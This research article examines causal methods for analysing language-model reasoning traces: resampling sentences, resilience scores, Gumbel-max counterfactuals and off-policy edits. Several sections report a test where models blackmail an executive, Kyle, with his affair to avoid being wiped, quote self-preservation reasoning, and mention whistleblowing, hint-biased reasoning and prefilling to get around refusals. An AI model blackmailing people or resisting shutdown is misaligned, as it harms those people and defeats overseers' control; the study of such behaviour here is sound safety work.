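The condition $T_i \not\approx S_i$ keeps only replacements that differ in meaning. Another model turns each sentence into a vector, and two sentences count as different if their vectors are less similar than those of the median pair. Without the condition, the model would often write the same sentence again, so an important sentence could seem to have no effect. The condition doesn't bias the comparison, because it defines the alternative treatment without using anything that comes later. It may work poorly for arithmetic, though, since "12 x 3 = 36" and "12 x 3 = 38" are nearly identical by most such measures.

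Bogdan and colleagues applied this method to 20 traces on ten hard math problems, with 100 continuations per sentence. Sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt influenced the final answer more than calculations did. When they instead interrupted the model and demanded an immediate answer, calculations had the most influence. One problem, which asks how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has, shows why the results differed. The model was first on track to answer 20, counting four binary digits for each of the five hexadecimal ones. In sentence 13 it turned to converting the number to decimal, which eventually led to the correct answer, 19. The share of correct continuations jumped at that sentence. Demanding an immediate answer there did not reveal the jump, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

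Even a sentence with a different meaning may not remove the original idea, since the model can express it again later. Macar and colleagues therefore measure resilience, the number of times they have to intervene before an idea stays away. They resample from the target sentence and look for the sentence in the new continuation that most resembles it. If the resemblance exceeds a threshold $\theta$, they cut the text at that sentence, add one to the count and resample from there. They stop when nothing exceeds the threshold, or after $K$ rounds. In symbols,

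$$\text{resilience}(S_i) = \min\big\{k : \max_j \text{sim}(S_i, S_j^{(k)}) \le \theta\big\}$$

where $S_j^{(k)}$ are the sentences of the continuation drawn after $k$ recurrences, and the score is $K$ if the idea never stays away.

Their third measure, which they call counterfactual++ importance, is meant to give the effect of an idea's complete absence:

$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\big]$$

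### Self-preservation in the blackmail scenario

Macar and colleagues used these measures to find out why models blackmail in a well-known test. The model plays Alex, an email assistant at a company whose emails show that an executive, Kyle, is about to have Alex wiped and is having an affair. For each of four models (Qwen-32B, Qwen3-235B, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra and DeepSeek-R1-0528), they collected 20 traces that led to blackmail and sampled 100 continuations per sentence. An AI judge sorted the responses into six categories, from acceptance to explicit blackmail.

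Sentences such as "My primary goal is survival" had the lowest resilience in all four models and disappeared after about one to four interventions. Their counterfactual++ importance was about 0.001 to 0.003. For a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, a divergence of that size is a change of two to four percentage points. Sentences that formulated a plan scored higher, whereas all kinds of sentences had scored about the same on the simpler measure of counterfactual importance.

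With 100 continuations per group and a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, chance alone gives an average estimate of about 0.01 for a sentence with no effect, so the estimates of 0.001 to 0.003 are indistinguishable from zero. The finding also doesn't rule out self-preservation as a motive, because the model can read about the wipe in the prompt's emails and could act to prevent it without ever writing that it wants to survive. Macar and colleagues likewise say that their result is not definitive evidence about self-preservation. Every prefix also comes from a trace that ended in blackmail, so the sentences may have a different effect in traces where the model was still undecided.

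### Selecting runs by what happens later

A more basic problem with the third measure is that it can show an effect where none exists, because it keeps only the runs in which the idea never returns. Whether the idea returns depends on what happens after the intervention, and those later events can also affect the outcome.

Suppose that a sentence about survival has no influence, and that half of the continuations end in blackmail with or without it. Suppose also that when the sentence is removed, the model still mentions survival later in 80% of the runs that end in blackmail and in 20% of the others. Of 100 runs without the sentence, 50 end in blackmail, and 10 of those never mention survival. Of the other 50, 40 never mention it. If we keep only the 50 runs that never mention survival, 20% end in blackmail. Comparing this with the 50% rate when the sentence is present would wrongly suggest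 that the sentence raises the blackmail rate by 30 points.

A theorem in *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026), a paper on forcing model output to follow a grammar, gives the general form of this distortion. Let $h(y)$ be the probability that a run starting with the text $y$ will eventually meet the condition. Among runs that do meet it, the probability of the next token $v$ is

$$p(v \mid y, \text{condition met}) = p(v \mid y)\,\frac{h(yv)}{h(y)}$$

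where $yv$ is the text $y$ followed by $v$. The filter thus favors every earlier choice that makes the condition more likely. In the example, runs heading for blackmail have a 0.2 chance of passing, compared with 0.5 overall. Their share falls by a factor of 0.4, from 50% to 20%.

Statisticians call this selection after treatment, and it occurs elsewhere in the study of reasoning traces. Researchers often test only traces that reached a correct answer. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model can reach a correct answer either by using its trace or by a shortcut. Among correct answers, those that didn't depend on the trace are more likely to have come from a shortcut, so the filter creates a link between not using the trace and taking a shortcut that may not exist across all answers.

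A similar bias affects people and models that judge a finished trace. He and colleagues asked an AI judge which step of a coding agent's run was at fault, first with the later steps hidden and then with them visible. In 59 of 70 runs, the judge blamed a later step once it could see what followed.

Selection does not readily explain why self-preservation scored near zero. In the example, it makes a sentence with no effect look important, whereas here it would have to cancel a real effect in all four models. Macar and colleagues also inserted self-preservation sentences into traces, both handwritten and resampled ones, and saw almost no change in the blackmail rate. That test involves no filter on later text. The high score for plans is more doubtful, because a run that never contains a plan to blackmail Kyle will rarely end in blackmail, whatever the effect of the particular sentence they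 removed.

### Redrawing instead of discarding

The resilience procedure solves this problem by keeping the text up to the point where an idea returns and drawing a new continuation from there, whereas a filter would discard the whole run. In the invented example, half of the runs are already heading for blackmail when survival comes up again. Redrawing a sentence that has no influence doesn't change this, so the blackmail rate stays at 50% and the estimated effect is correctly zero.

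Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, compare a similar pair of procedures for outputs that must follow a format such as JSON. One discards every finished output that breaks the rules, and the other blocks forbidden tokens at each step. The results can differ, as in an invented case where strings of three random bits must contain exactly one 1. Discarding all other strings leaves 100, 010 and 001 equally likely. Blocking forbidden bits at each step gives 100 half of the time, because the first bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the other two strings a quarter of the time each. Dang and colleagues want the distribution that discarding produces and regard the step-by-step one as biased. For a causal question, step-by-step blocking is preferable because it never uses later events to decide which earlier choices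 to keep.

Macar and colleagues, however, define only the resilience score with this procedure. Their formula for counterfactual++ importance still conditions on the idea never returning, and they describe using the resilience analysis to identify the runs from which the idea is gone. If every run goes through the redraws and counts toward the result, the comparison is a valid experiment on blocking an idea, regardless of the formula. If runs that reach the limit of $K$ rounds drop out, some selection remains, and it is worst for the most resilient ideas. The algorithm also cuts at the sentence most similar to the target, which may not be the first similar one. An earlier repetition can then stay in the text, and excluding runs where this happens would again require a filter.

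A cleaner version would apply the same redrawing rule to every run, count all of them, and report how many still contained the idea at the limit. It would measure the effect of blocking an idea throughout the trace rather than the effect of one sentence. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) recommends a related design for sequences of reasoning steps. Statistical adjustment of finished traces must assume that no hidden factor influences both the steps and the outcome, and choosing each step at random removes the need for that assumption.

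### Moving hinted reasoning to a prompt without the hint

Resampling can also show how a hint in the prompt affects the reasoning over the course of a trace. Macar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with hints that suggested a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They selected 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by at least ten percentage points. For each question, they picked a trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

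They then cut each trace after every sentence in turn, placed the opening part in a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations. If $S_1, \dots, S_i$ are the transplanted sentences, each point estimates

$$g(i) = P(\text{hinted answer} \mid \text{no hint}, S_1, \dots, S_i)$$

The difference $g(i) - g(0)$ is the influence carried by the first $i$ sentences. This applies the logic of the natural indirect effect to progressively longer prefixes of the trace.

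The share of answers matching the hint usually rose gradually as the transplanted part of the reasoning grew longer. Macar and colleagues conclude that hints act smoothly and cumulatively rather than through a single decisive step. Without the hint, the model did not immediately reject the biased reasoning. The hint also seems to discourage backtracking, since "Wait" appeared 30% less often in traces written under it. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint biases many small choices about which facts to recall and when to backtrack.

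The sample size is adequate for the claim about decisive steps, because 100 continuations per position are enough to detect a jump of 40 percentage points at one sentence. A five-point change between neighboring sentences could be sampling noise.

The height of the curves is less informative because the sample included only traces that ended in the hinted answer. The share of hinted answers was therefore bound to be high by the end, and a trace that reached the same wrong answer without a hint might well show a similar gradual rise. To estimate the hint's average indirect effect, one would need to compare a random sample of traces written with the hint, including those that did not end in the hinted answer, with traces written without the hint. Zaman and Srivastava made that kind of comparison, but only for complete traces.

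## Asking what one particular output would have been

Sampling many continuations after an edit shows how often each answer would occur, but not what would have happened in one particular run. Suppose a model answered 41 to the arithmetic question, and someone asks whether that run would still have ended in 41 if the model had written 38 instead of 36. The run depended partly on the sampler's random draws, so an exact answer requires keeping those draws the same.

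*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete et al., 2024) distinguishes interventional questions from counterfactual ones, which researchers often confuse. An interventional question is about what a model produces after a change, while a counterfactual question is about what an existing output would have been if the change had been in place when the model generated it.

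Chatzi and colleagues illustrate the difference with the model whose favorite color was blue, "the color of the sea". If a researcher changes blue to purple and samples the rest with new randomness, the model may continue with "Thanks for asking". With the original randomness, it may write "It is the color of lavender", which keeps the form of the original sentence. Reusing the random seed doesn't reproduce the original randomness for each token, because the new run starts partway through the response but uses random numbers from the beginning of the sequence.

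### Reusing the sampler's noise

Both groups hold the randomness fixed with the Gumbel-max model. At each step, the sampler does the following:

1. It takes the logarithm of every token's probability.
2. It draws a separate noise term for every token, by picking a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and computing $-\log(-\log u)$. These terms follow what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution.
3. It adds each token's noise to its log probability and outputs the token with the largest sum.

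With $D_{i,t}$ for the probability of token $t$ at step $i$ and $U_{i,t}$ for its noise, the chosen token is

$$T_i = \arg\max_t \big(\log D_{i,t} + U_{i,t}\big)$$

This sampling method is valid because it selects each token with exactly the probability that the network gave it. To generate a counterfactual, a researcher edits the text, has the network compute new probabilities, and reuses the original noise at every later step. Saving a noise term for each token in the vocabulary would take a lot of memory, so Chatzi and colleagues save the random number generator's state at each step and regenerate the noise from it.

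Suppose there are only two tokens, A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and the sampler picked A. An edit earlier in the text changes both probabilities to 0.5. If the noise was 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B, the original sums of log-probability and noise were -0.21 for A and -0.42 for B, so A won. After the edit, the sums are -0.39 and -0.19, so B wins. With some other noise values, A would have won both times.

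After the edit, the model outputs A whenever A's noise is larger than B's, which happens in half of all runs. It also output A in every one of those runs before the edit, when A had the higher probability. Since the model originally output A in 60% of runs, it still outputs A in 0.5/0.6, or about 83%, of those runs after the edit. Fresh sampling would give A only half the time.

Every run that originally produced B keeps B. Over all runs, A therefore appears with probability 0.6 × 0.83 ≈ 0.5, just as it does with fresh sampling. Reusing the noise changes which new output is paired with which old one, but not the average effect of the edit, so independent resampling is enough to estimate that average.

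### When an edit can change the sampled token

The causal use of this model comes from medicine. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, wanted to know whether patients who died under a physician's treatment would have lived under a policy that a computer had learned. They looked for a rule that would exclude implausible answers, and proposed counterfactual stability. Let $p$ be the probabilities before a change and $p'$ those after it, and suppose that outcome $i$ occurred. Then the outcome after the change cannot be $j$ if

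$$\frac{p'_i}{p_i} \ge \frac{p'_j}{p_j}$$

Another outcome can replace the original one only if the edit multiplies its probability by a larger factor than the original's. If an edit raises the probability of A from 0.6 to 0.7 and lowers that of B from 0.4 to 0.3, a run that produced A must still produce A. The Gumbel-max model satisfies this rule because it keeps the noise fixed, so B can overtake A only if B's log probability rises relative to A's.

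With two tokens, stability alone settles the answer. In the earlier example B rose from 0.4 to 0.5, so every run with B keeps it, and the additional 0.1 must come from runs that had A. With more tokens, stability excludes some answers but doesn't determine the rest. The Gumbel-max model does, and its formula for the chance that the original token $i$ survives is

$$P(\text{same token}) = \frac{1}{p_i \sum_j \max\left(p_j/p_i,\; p'_j/p'_i\right)}$$

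The formula can strongly favor the original token. Suppose a token has a probability of 1% both before and after an edit, while the other 99% moves from one alternative to another. If the sampler originally picked the rare token, the formula gives it a 50% chance of being picked again after the edit, compared with 1% under fresh sampling. This is because the token could only have been picked with unusually favorable noise, and the same noise is used again after the edit.

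Oberst and Sontag applied the model to 1,000 simulated sepsis patients. About 10% of them died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the learned policy. Inspecting one of these cases showed why the claim was wrong. The policy stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, because it had learned from data that did not include glucose. Here the counterfactuals were useful for choosing which cases to inspect, even though they were false.

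### Why sampled text cannot settle the answer

Other ways of using randomness produce the same probabilities before and after an edit but different counterfactuals. The two-token example shows how far they can disagree:

| Sampler | A before the edit | A after the edit | Chance that a run with A keeps A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel noise, reused | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Fresh randomness | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
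| One number $u$, reused: A if $u$ < 0.6 before the edit, A if $u$ > 0.5 after it | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.17 |

No amount of sampled text can show which row is right, because each run happens either with the edit or without it. Researchers in causal inference call a quantity non-identifiable when the data cannot determine it in this way.

The sampler in the last row is contrived, but ordinary samplers also give different counterfactuals. When a sampler draws one number between 0 and 1, its counterfactuals depend on the fixed order in which it arranges the outcomes. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four outcomes, whose probabilities change from 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. If outcome 2 occurred and the order is 1, 2, 3, 4, the counterfactual is always outcome 3, even though outcome 3 became less likely and outcome 2 did not. If the last two are swapped, it is always outcome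 4. Stability rules out outcome 3. Under the Gumbel-max model, the result stays outcome 2 in 77% of cases and changes to outcome 4 in the rest.

Ravfogel and colleagues argue for Gumbel noise by assuming that a choice among more than two options results from adding independent noise, drawn from the same distribution, to fixed scores. If the resulting probabilities have the softmax form that language models use, the noise must be Gumbel. The assumption comes from a 1927 model of human judgment by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, and nothing about a language model requires it. Ravfogel and colleagues present their use of Gumbel noise as an appeal to precedent and note that other noise models also satisfy stability.

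In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) rejects the premise that a counterfactual must reuse the original run's noise. If sampling is truly random, the original run carries no information about what would have followed a different prompt, and running the model again on the new prompt gives the counterfactual. On this view, stability, the preference for outputs close to the original, is optional. It suits some purposes but hinders others, such as searching for a small prompt change that leads to a very different answer. Real samplers use pseudorandom numbers, so in principle their code and stored state would determine one answer, but that answer could depend on arbitrary details such as the order of the vocabulary.

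The disagreement is partly about what "would have" means when chance is involved. Experiments can't resolve that, but they can show how much it matters in a given case, because the error rates with and without the edit limit the possible answers. In the invented arithmetic example, these rates are 69.5% and 2%. For a run that ended correctly, the chance that the edit would have made it wrong must therefore lie between 68.9% and 70.9%, whatever the noise model. But if a model solves a problem half the time both with and without an edit, the edit may have reversed the result of every run or of none. Researchers often choose problems of intermediate difficulty, where claims about single runs depend most on the noise model.

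### Stories and census records

Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B-Instruct write a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island but loses everyone she loves. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. With fresh sampling noise, the wording diverged after a few tokens, but with the original noise, the story stayed nearly the same until the captain reached the island, then ended with her lost love returning. Since the noise was the same, the new ending can only have come from changes in the token probabilities. Deleting "trusty" from the description of her ship changed only the last few words.

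A larger test used answers to 2,000 user questions, with one random token replaced in the first half of each answer and, separately, one in the second half. In both Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, the regenerated text was closer to the original with reused noise than with fresh noise. This held even when the sampler excluded improbable tokens, although excluding them can violate stability. Reusing the single random number of the fixed-order sampler also brought the text closer to the original, though less than reusing Gumbel noise did. Closeness alone doesn't make a counterfactual correct, because stability itself favors text close to the original.

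Chatzi and colleagues also used the method to look for bias. In census records that Llama had generated for 114 fictional people with an income, they changed each person's sex and regenerated the fields after it. Most of the men would have had the same or a lower income if they had been women, and most of the women would have had the same or a higher income if they had been men. The median income in the original records was the same for both sexes, so comparing medians would not have shown this.

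Fresh sampling could also have found the average change in income, which is the same under any noise model. The share of people whose income would have changed depends on the noise model. Gumbel noise favors the original value, so some of the unchanged incomes may reflect the sampler and not how the model treats men and women.

### Recovering noise from finished text

Chatzi and colleagues need the sampler's state from the original run, which most logs don't contain. Ravfogel and colleagues instead infer noise that could have produced the text, a procedure they call hindsight Gumbel sampling. For each token in the text:

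1. Draw a value for the winning sum. When the scores are log probabilities, it follows a standard Gumbel distribution.
2. Draw a sum for every other token from its own Gumbel distribution, cut off at the winning value so that the observed token still wins.
3. Subtract each token's log probability from its sum. What remains is its noise.

In the two-token example, suppose the winning sum for A is 0.2 and the sum for B is -0.3. Subtracting the original log probabilities (-0.51 and -0.92) gives noise of 0.71 for A and 0.62 for B, so A wins again after the edit. Had the sum for B been 0, its noise would have been 0.92, and B would have won after the edit. Many noise values could have produced the same text, so the method yields a distribution of counterfactuals. In this example, repeated draws of those values would give A 83% of the time.

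Ravfogel and colleagues used recovered noise to study changes to the model while keeping the prompt the same. They used MEMIT, which rewrites a single fact by adjusting some of the network's weights, to make GPT2-XL place the Louvre in Rome and koalas in New Zealand. They also steered activations toward honesty or from male to female biographies, and compared Llama 3 8B with its instruction-tuned version. For each change, they had the original model continue the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences, then generated the counterfactual continuations.

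An unchanged model would reproduce every sentence exactly, so any difference comes from the intervention. Fresh sampling has no such baseline, because two samples from the same model usually differ. MEMIT was the most precise technique, but even its counterfactuals differed from the originals by about 10% to 15% in edit distance, a count of changed characters or words relative to length. After an edit about koalas, the model described a species as native to Switzerland and Italy instead of Mexico and Central America. Steering for gender changed one assistant professor's field from education to microbiology.

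Edit distance can exaggerate an intervention's side effects. One early change in wording alters the context for everything after it. Each noise term is also tied to a token position, so if the counterfactual text becomes one token longer, the later noise terms fall at different points in the sentence.

The next test used 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris. After the edit, 54.6% of the counterfactuals mentioned Rome and 45.4% still mentioned Paris. The Paris figure probably makes the edit look less effective than it was, because reusing the noise favors the original word and three of the thirteen prompts already contained "Paris", which no continuation could remove. The counterfactuals also changed unrelated details. In one, the museum's founding moved from 1308 to 1108 and its founder became Pope Hadrian.

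Hindsight sampling also works on text that people wrote, if the model is treated as a stand-in for the writer. *Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) uses it to produce improved versions of student writing that stay close to the original, with an adjustable multiplier on the noise to control the closeness. On summaries by schoolchildren, reusing noise with an untrained Llama 3.1 8B raised similarity to the original from 0.31 to 0.56 on a scale up to 1. Training the model to imitate student writing first raised similarity to 0.80, but the revised summaries no longer matched the requested scores at all. Further training to distinguish scores restored the match but lowered similarity to 0.39. McNichols and colleagues call the Gumbel-max model a modeling choice and caution that it does not describe how students write.

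### When the same token means something else

Given the same new probabilities, reusing Gumbel noise makes the observed token at least as likely as fresh sampling would. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, object that this can preserve the token without preserving the meaning of the choice. In their example, an agent in a text game meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. A researcher asks what the agent would have done if it had met a lion, where option 2 is to confront the animal. Reusing the token's noise makes option 2 more likely, even though the original choice was cautious.

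Their remedy is to reason about a category of action, such as cautious or courageous. They infer the noise behind the observed category, use it to work out the category in the new situation, and then draw an action that fits this category, weighted by how likely the model is to produce it in that situation. The method needs only samples from the model. The categories can come from an expert or another language model.

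Suppose the cautious options have a total probability of 0.6 with the bear and 0.5 with the lion. If the category follows the Gumbel-max model, an agent that was cautious with the bear has a 0.83 probability of staying cautious with the lion, as in the two-token case. If the cautious options are option 1, with a probability of 0.2 in the lion scene, and option 3, with 0.3, their counterfactual probabilities are 0.33 and 0.50. Option 2 falls from 0.50 to 0.17, whereas reusing the token's noise would have raised it.

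Pona and colleagues compared the two approaches on 250 biographies after the gender steering that Ravfogel and colleagues had used, and on Reddit comments after replacing the last token of the prompt. They measured how often the most probable category in the counterfactual differed from the original one:

| Test | Category | Token-level noise | Category-level noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, GPT2-XL | Profession | 40% | 4% |
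| Reddit comments, GPT2-XL | Emotion | 32% | 2% |
| Reddit comments, Llama 3.2 1B | Emotion | 37% | 5% |

The advantage was smaller when a language model chose the categories. For Reddit comments with Llama, the category changed in 41% of cases, compared with 67% for token-level noise.

The measure favors the new method because it infers its noise from the same category that the test checks. The table also doesn't show that steering changes fewer professions than Ravfogel and colleagues' examples suggest. Pona and colleagues prove that their counterfactuals, averaged over the noise, match fresh sampling, and the same holds for token-level counterfactuals. Both approaches can therefore produce the same shift in the overall mix of professions while pairing the old and new biographies differently.

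The answer also depends on which category the method tracks. Hiding from the bear and running from it are both cautious, so a method that tracks only caution treats them alike. If the method instead tracked whether the agent stays put, hiding from the bear would make the agent more likely to stay put when the lion appears.

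## Edits the model would not have written itself

Researchers can put any token into a prefix, even one the model would almost never choose there. After "12 x 3 =" a model might write "38" once in a hundred runs, but it would practically never write "scarf". The network still computes probabilities for the text after "12 x 3 = scarf", so a researcher can sample continuations and report an effect. That effect may reveal little about how the model reaches its answers in ordinary use.

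### When an edit has support

An edit has support if the model has a real chance of writing the new text after the same prefix. Statisticians also call this condition positivity or overlap. In medicine, a lack of support means a lack of data. If doctors never give a drug to pregnant patients, their records can't show what it would do to them. With a language model, researchers can still collect data on an unsupported edit, because the network accepts any sequence of tokens. The experiment correctly estimates what happens when someone sets the token, but that situation doesn't arise when the model writes on its own.

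A token's contribution to a model's ordinary errors depends on its effect and on how often it occurs. In the invented arithmetic example, writing 38 raises the error rate by 67.5 percentage points. If the model writes 38 in 1% of runs, this adds about 0.7 points to the overall error rate. If "scarf" occurs once in a billion runs, it adds almost nothing, even if every answer that follows it is wrong.

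The network gives every token a probability above zero, so the model could in principle have written any edit itself, unless the sampler excludes improbable tokens. A useful definition needs a probability threshold, but it is hard to set one for whole sentences because even a typical sentence can be very improbable. A sentence of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, for example, has a probability of about one in a million but may still be typical of the model. Macar and colleagues use a description instead of a numerical threshold. They call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced it from the preceding text, and off-policy if it could not.

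Tests of how a model continues text it might never have written should use off-policy edits. Developers prefill such text to force a format, and attackers do so to get around refusals. Off-policy edits cause difficulty when researchers use them to learn how a model's own reasoning leads to its answers.

### Inserted text as evidence about the writer

A researcher who changes a correct product from 36 to 38 usually wants to change only that number. But models learn from text that people wrote, where a wrong product is often a sign of a careless writer, a joke or an exercise in finding mistakes. A good predictor of such text should therefore change its predictions about the text that follows.

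*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) explains the underlying problem with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert's choices learns that the opened box always contains the prize. If the model then has to choose a box without knowing where the prize is, it picks one at random and treats the choice as if the expert had made it. It therefore predicts a prize with certainty, although the correct probability is one half.

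Let $\theta$ be the location of the prize and $a$ the box that someone opens. If that is box 1, treating the choice as evidence gives

$$P(\theta = 1 \mid a = 1) = \frac{1 \times \tfrac{1}{2}}{1 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0 \times \tfrac{1}{2}} = 1$$

because the expert always opens box 1 when the prize is there and never when it isn't. Treating the choice as an intervention gives

$$P(\theta = 1 \mid do(a = 1)) = P(\theta = 1) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

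because a choice made without knowledge of the prize contains no information about it. Ortega and colleagues call the false certainty a self-delusion. They argue that a model should treat its own actions as interventions and use only observations from outside as evidence.

A token edit creates a similar mismatch. The researcher intends the 38 as a bare intervention, but the network processes it like any other text. Suppose 2% of the worked solutions in the training data come from careless writers, who get such a product wrong 25% of the time, while everyone else gets it wrong 0.5% of the time. After a wrong product, an ideal predictor would raise the probability that the writer is careless from 2% to 51%. It would then assign a higher probability to mistakes in later steps, including steps that don't use the 38.

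A typed 38 and a sampled 38 still lead to the same distribution of continuations, as noted earlier, because the network makes the same inference from both. The hidden factor, the kind of writer, belongs to the process that produced the training text, so it does not bias the estimate of the edit's total effect on the model, but it does make that effect harder to interpret. Extra errors after the edit could come from the model using 38 in its sum or from the model imitating a careless writer.

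Treating inserted text as evidence and treating it as an intervention give the same result when the hidden factor is already known. If the context states where the prize is, the choice of box adds no information. Ortega and colleagues note that a context rich enough to identify the task has much the same effect. An edit late in a long, careful trace should therefore provide less evidence about the writer than the same edit near the beginning. Ortega and colleagues also show that the error signals used in training can teach a model to treat data either as evidence or as an intervention, so a model's reaction to inserted text may depend on how developers trained it after the initial training on human text.

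### Handwritten and resampled sentences

Macar and colleagues tested whether on-policy and off-policy sentences have different effects. They used the blackmail scenario and a similar whistleblowing scenario, in which the model exposes private information. They edited the reasoning traces, inserting sentences that might deter the model by raising an alternative, mentioning consequences or ethics, expressing doubt, calling for a pause, or questioning the plan.

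The researchers wrote some of the off-policy sentences themselves and took the others from traces by other models or from other traces by the same model. To get on-policy sentences, they had the model write a batch of possible next sentences from the existing trace and kept those whose meaning was close enough to the intended one.

The off-policy sentences barely changed how often the model resorted to blackmail or whistleblowing. The resampled sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behavior. Macar and colleagues also classified what happened right after the insertion, using the 128 characters on either side. The model could carry on as before (no effect), acknowledge the sentence but keep its plan, or shift its plan. They repeated this local test on math problems:

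| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect, plan shift | Whistleblowing: no effect, plan shift | Math: no effect, plan shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5%, 64.7% | 14.0%, 78.5% | 9.2%, 64.7% |
| From another model | 26.1%, 64.2% | 25.7%, 70.5% | 24.2%, 49.9% |
| From another trace by the same model | 27.6%, 62.0% | 17.8%, 77.8% | 22.5%, 48.6% |
| Resampled | 11.4%, 67.4% | 7.1%, 87.4% | 32.3%, 55.1% |

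In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored resampled sentences about 15 percentage points less often than the others. It acknowledged them about 11 points more often but shifted its plan only about 4 points more often. The difference in plan shifts was larger in the whistleblowing scenario, at 9 to 17 points.

In math the pattern partly reversed. The model ignored resampled sentences most often and handwritten ones least often, and handwritten sentences also caused the most plan shifts. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context than remarks about strategy do. But resampled sentences scored highest on a scale of how much the text changed (3.84 out of 5, against 3.49 to 3.59 for the others), so which kind of sentence had the larger local effect depends on the measure.

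Off-policy sentences in the blackmail scenario caused a plan shift more than 60% of the time, yet hardly changed the outcome. One possible reason is that 128 characters is only about 20 words, and the model may return to its old plan afterwards. The new plan can also be no better than the old one. In one example, the researchers inserted "But wait, is this really the right approach?" after a sentence about Kyle's passcode. The model then considered telling others about Kyle's affair so that they would remove him before he could wipe the system, which counted as a plan shift.

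### Do off-policy edits understate influence?

Macar and colleagues conclude that off-policy edits can understate or distort a step's influence. In a 2026 presentation, they explain that such text triggers error correction, so the model ignores or overwrites it. Their examples fit this account. In one, they inserted "But I'm not sure" from another model's trace after a sentence about the passcode, and the model moved on to processing its emails.

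Another explanation is that resampled sentences are available only at certain points. Where a model might write "But is that ethical?", its decision may already be uncertain, so almost any expression of doubt could change it. Suppose a set of traces has 100 positions where a sentence could be inserted. At 20 of them the model's decision is uncertain, and a sentence of doubt lowers the blackmail rate from 60% to 20%, whether the model or a researcher wrote it. At the other 80, such a sentence changes nothing. Handwritten sentences can be inserted at all 100 positions, so they lower the rate by 8 percentage points on average. If the model produces doubts only at the 20 uncertain positions, resampled sentences lower it by 40 points. Resampling then looks five times as effective, even though both kinds of sentence have the same effect wherever both are available.

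Macar and colleagues planned to compare the different kinds of inserted sentence at matched positions. In each trace, they targeted the five sentences that mattered most by their measure of counterfactual importance, and they found similar results at random positions. But a resampled sentence can be inserted only where at least one candidate passes the filter for meaning, and this applies to random positions too. The paper does not report how many positions meet this condition. For the math problems, the standard error of the average effect is 0.06 for resampled sentences and 0.02 for each of the other kinds. If the scores vary about equally, each of the other kinds had roughly nine times as many insertions, although rounding makes this a loose estimate. The positions in the final comparison were therefore probably not matched.

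Resampled sentences also tend to fit what came before them. In one blackmail trace, the model speculated that Kyle's lover might have his passcode because she had his tie. The resampled next sentence, "However, that's speculative", is an objection to that particular idea, whereas "But I'm not sure" could follow almost anything. Comparing the two therefore measures the effect of a relevant objection as well as the effect of staying on-policy.

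Who wrote a sentence makes no difference, as with the typed and the sampled 38, so the gap between the two groups must come from which sentences they contain and where they were inserted. Sentences from other traces by the same model should share its style, yet they did about as poorly as handwritten ones, so style alone can't explain the gap. Macar and colleagues also had an AI agent with access to the model's token probabilities write sentences. These were less effective than resampled ones, so a high probability doesn't seem to be enough either.

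Both explanations are probably partly right. To separate them, a researcher could take only the positions where the filter finds a resampled sentence and insert a handwritten sentence with the same specific content at each one. If the gap remained, the wording itself would matter. If it disappeared, the published difference would mostly reflect the positions where the model's reasoning could still change.

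Even if the effects are real, averages over resampled positions cover only expressions of doubt that the model might have written itself. Those are the cases a researcher needs to explain the model's ordinary behavior, but they don't show what an expression of doubt would do at points where the model would never write one.

### How often models notice an edit

If a model can tell that someone has altered its text, it may respond to the alteration instead of the content. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell, using harmless preferences such as indie or blockbuster games. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way across seven rewordings. They then inserted text arguing for one of the options into the model's reasoning, the first 25 or so words of its answer, or an earlier turn of the conversation.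 Afterward, they asked the model whether any of the earlier text was not its own, and it had to answer without reasoning first.

Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of the insertions that opposed its preferences, depending on where they were, and never disowned an unaltered response. With the most helpful prompt, its detection rate for altered reasoning rose to 95%. Letting the model reason before it answered, or describing the insertion method in detail, improved detection considerably. Warning the model before it responded also improved detection but caused false alarms on unaltered text.

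Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, found much weaker detection in four large open-weight models. They altered half of the traces, then told the model that someone might have changed its reasoning. The changes included deleting the second half of the trace, replacing the whole trace with another model's, and inserting a sentence about the Amazon rainforest. Accuracy was usually slightly above chance (50%), though often not significantly so, and it was at chance without the warning.

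Accuracy on an even mix of altered and unaltered traces combines the detection rate $H$ and the false-positive rate $F$:

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(H + 1 - F)$$

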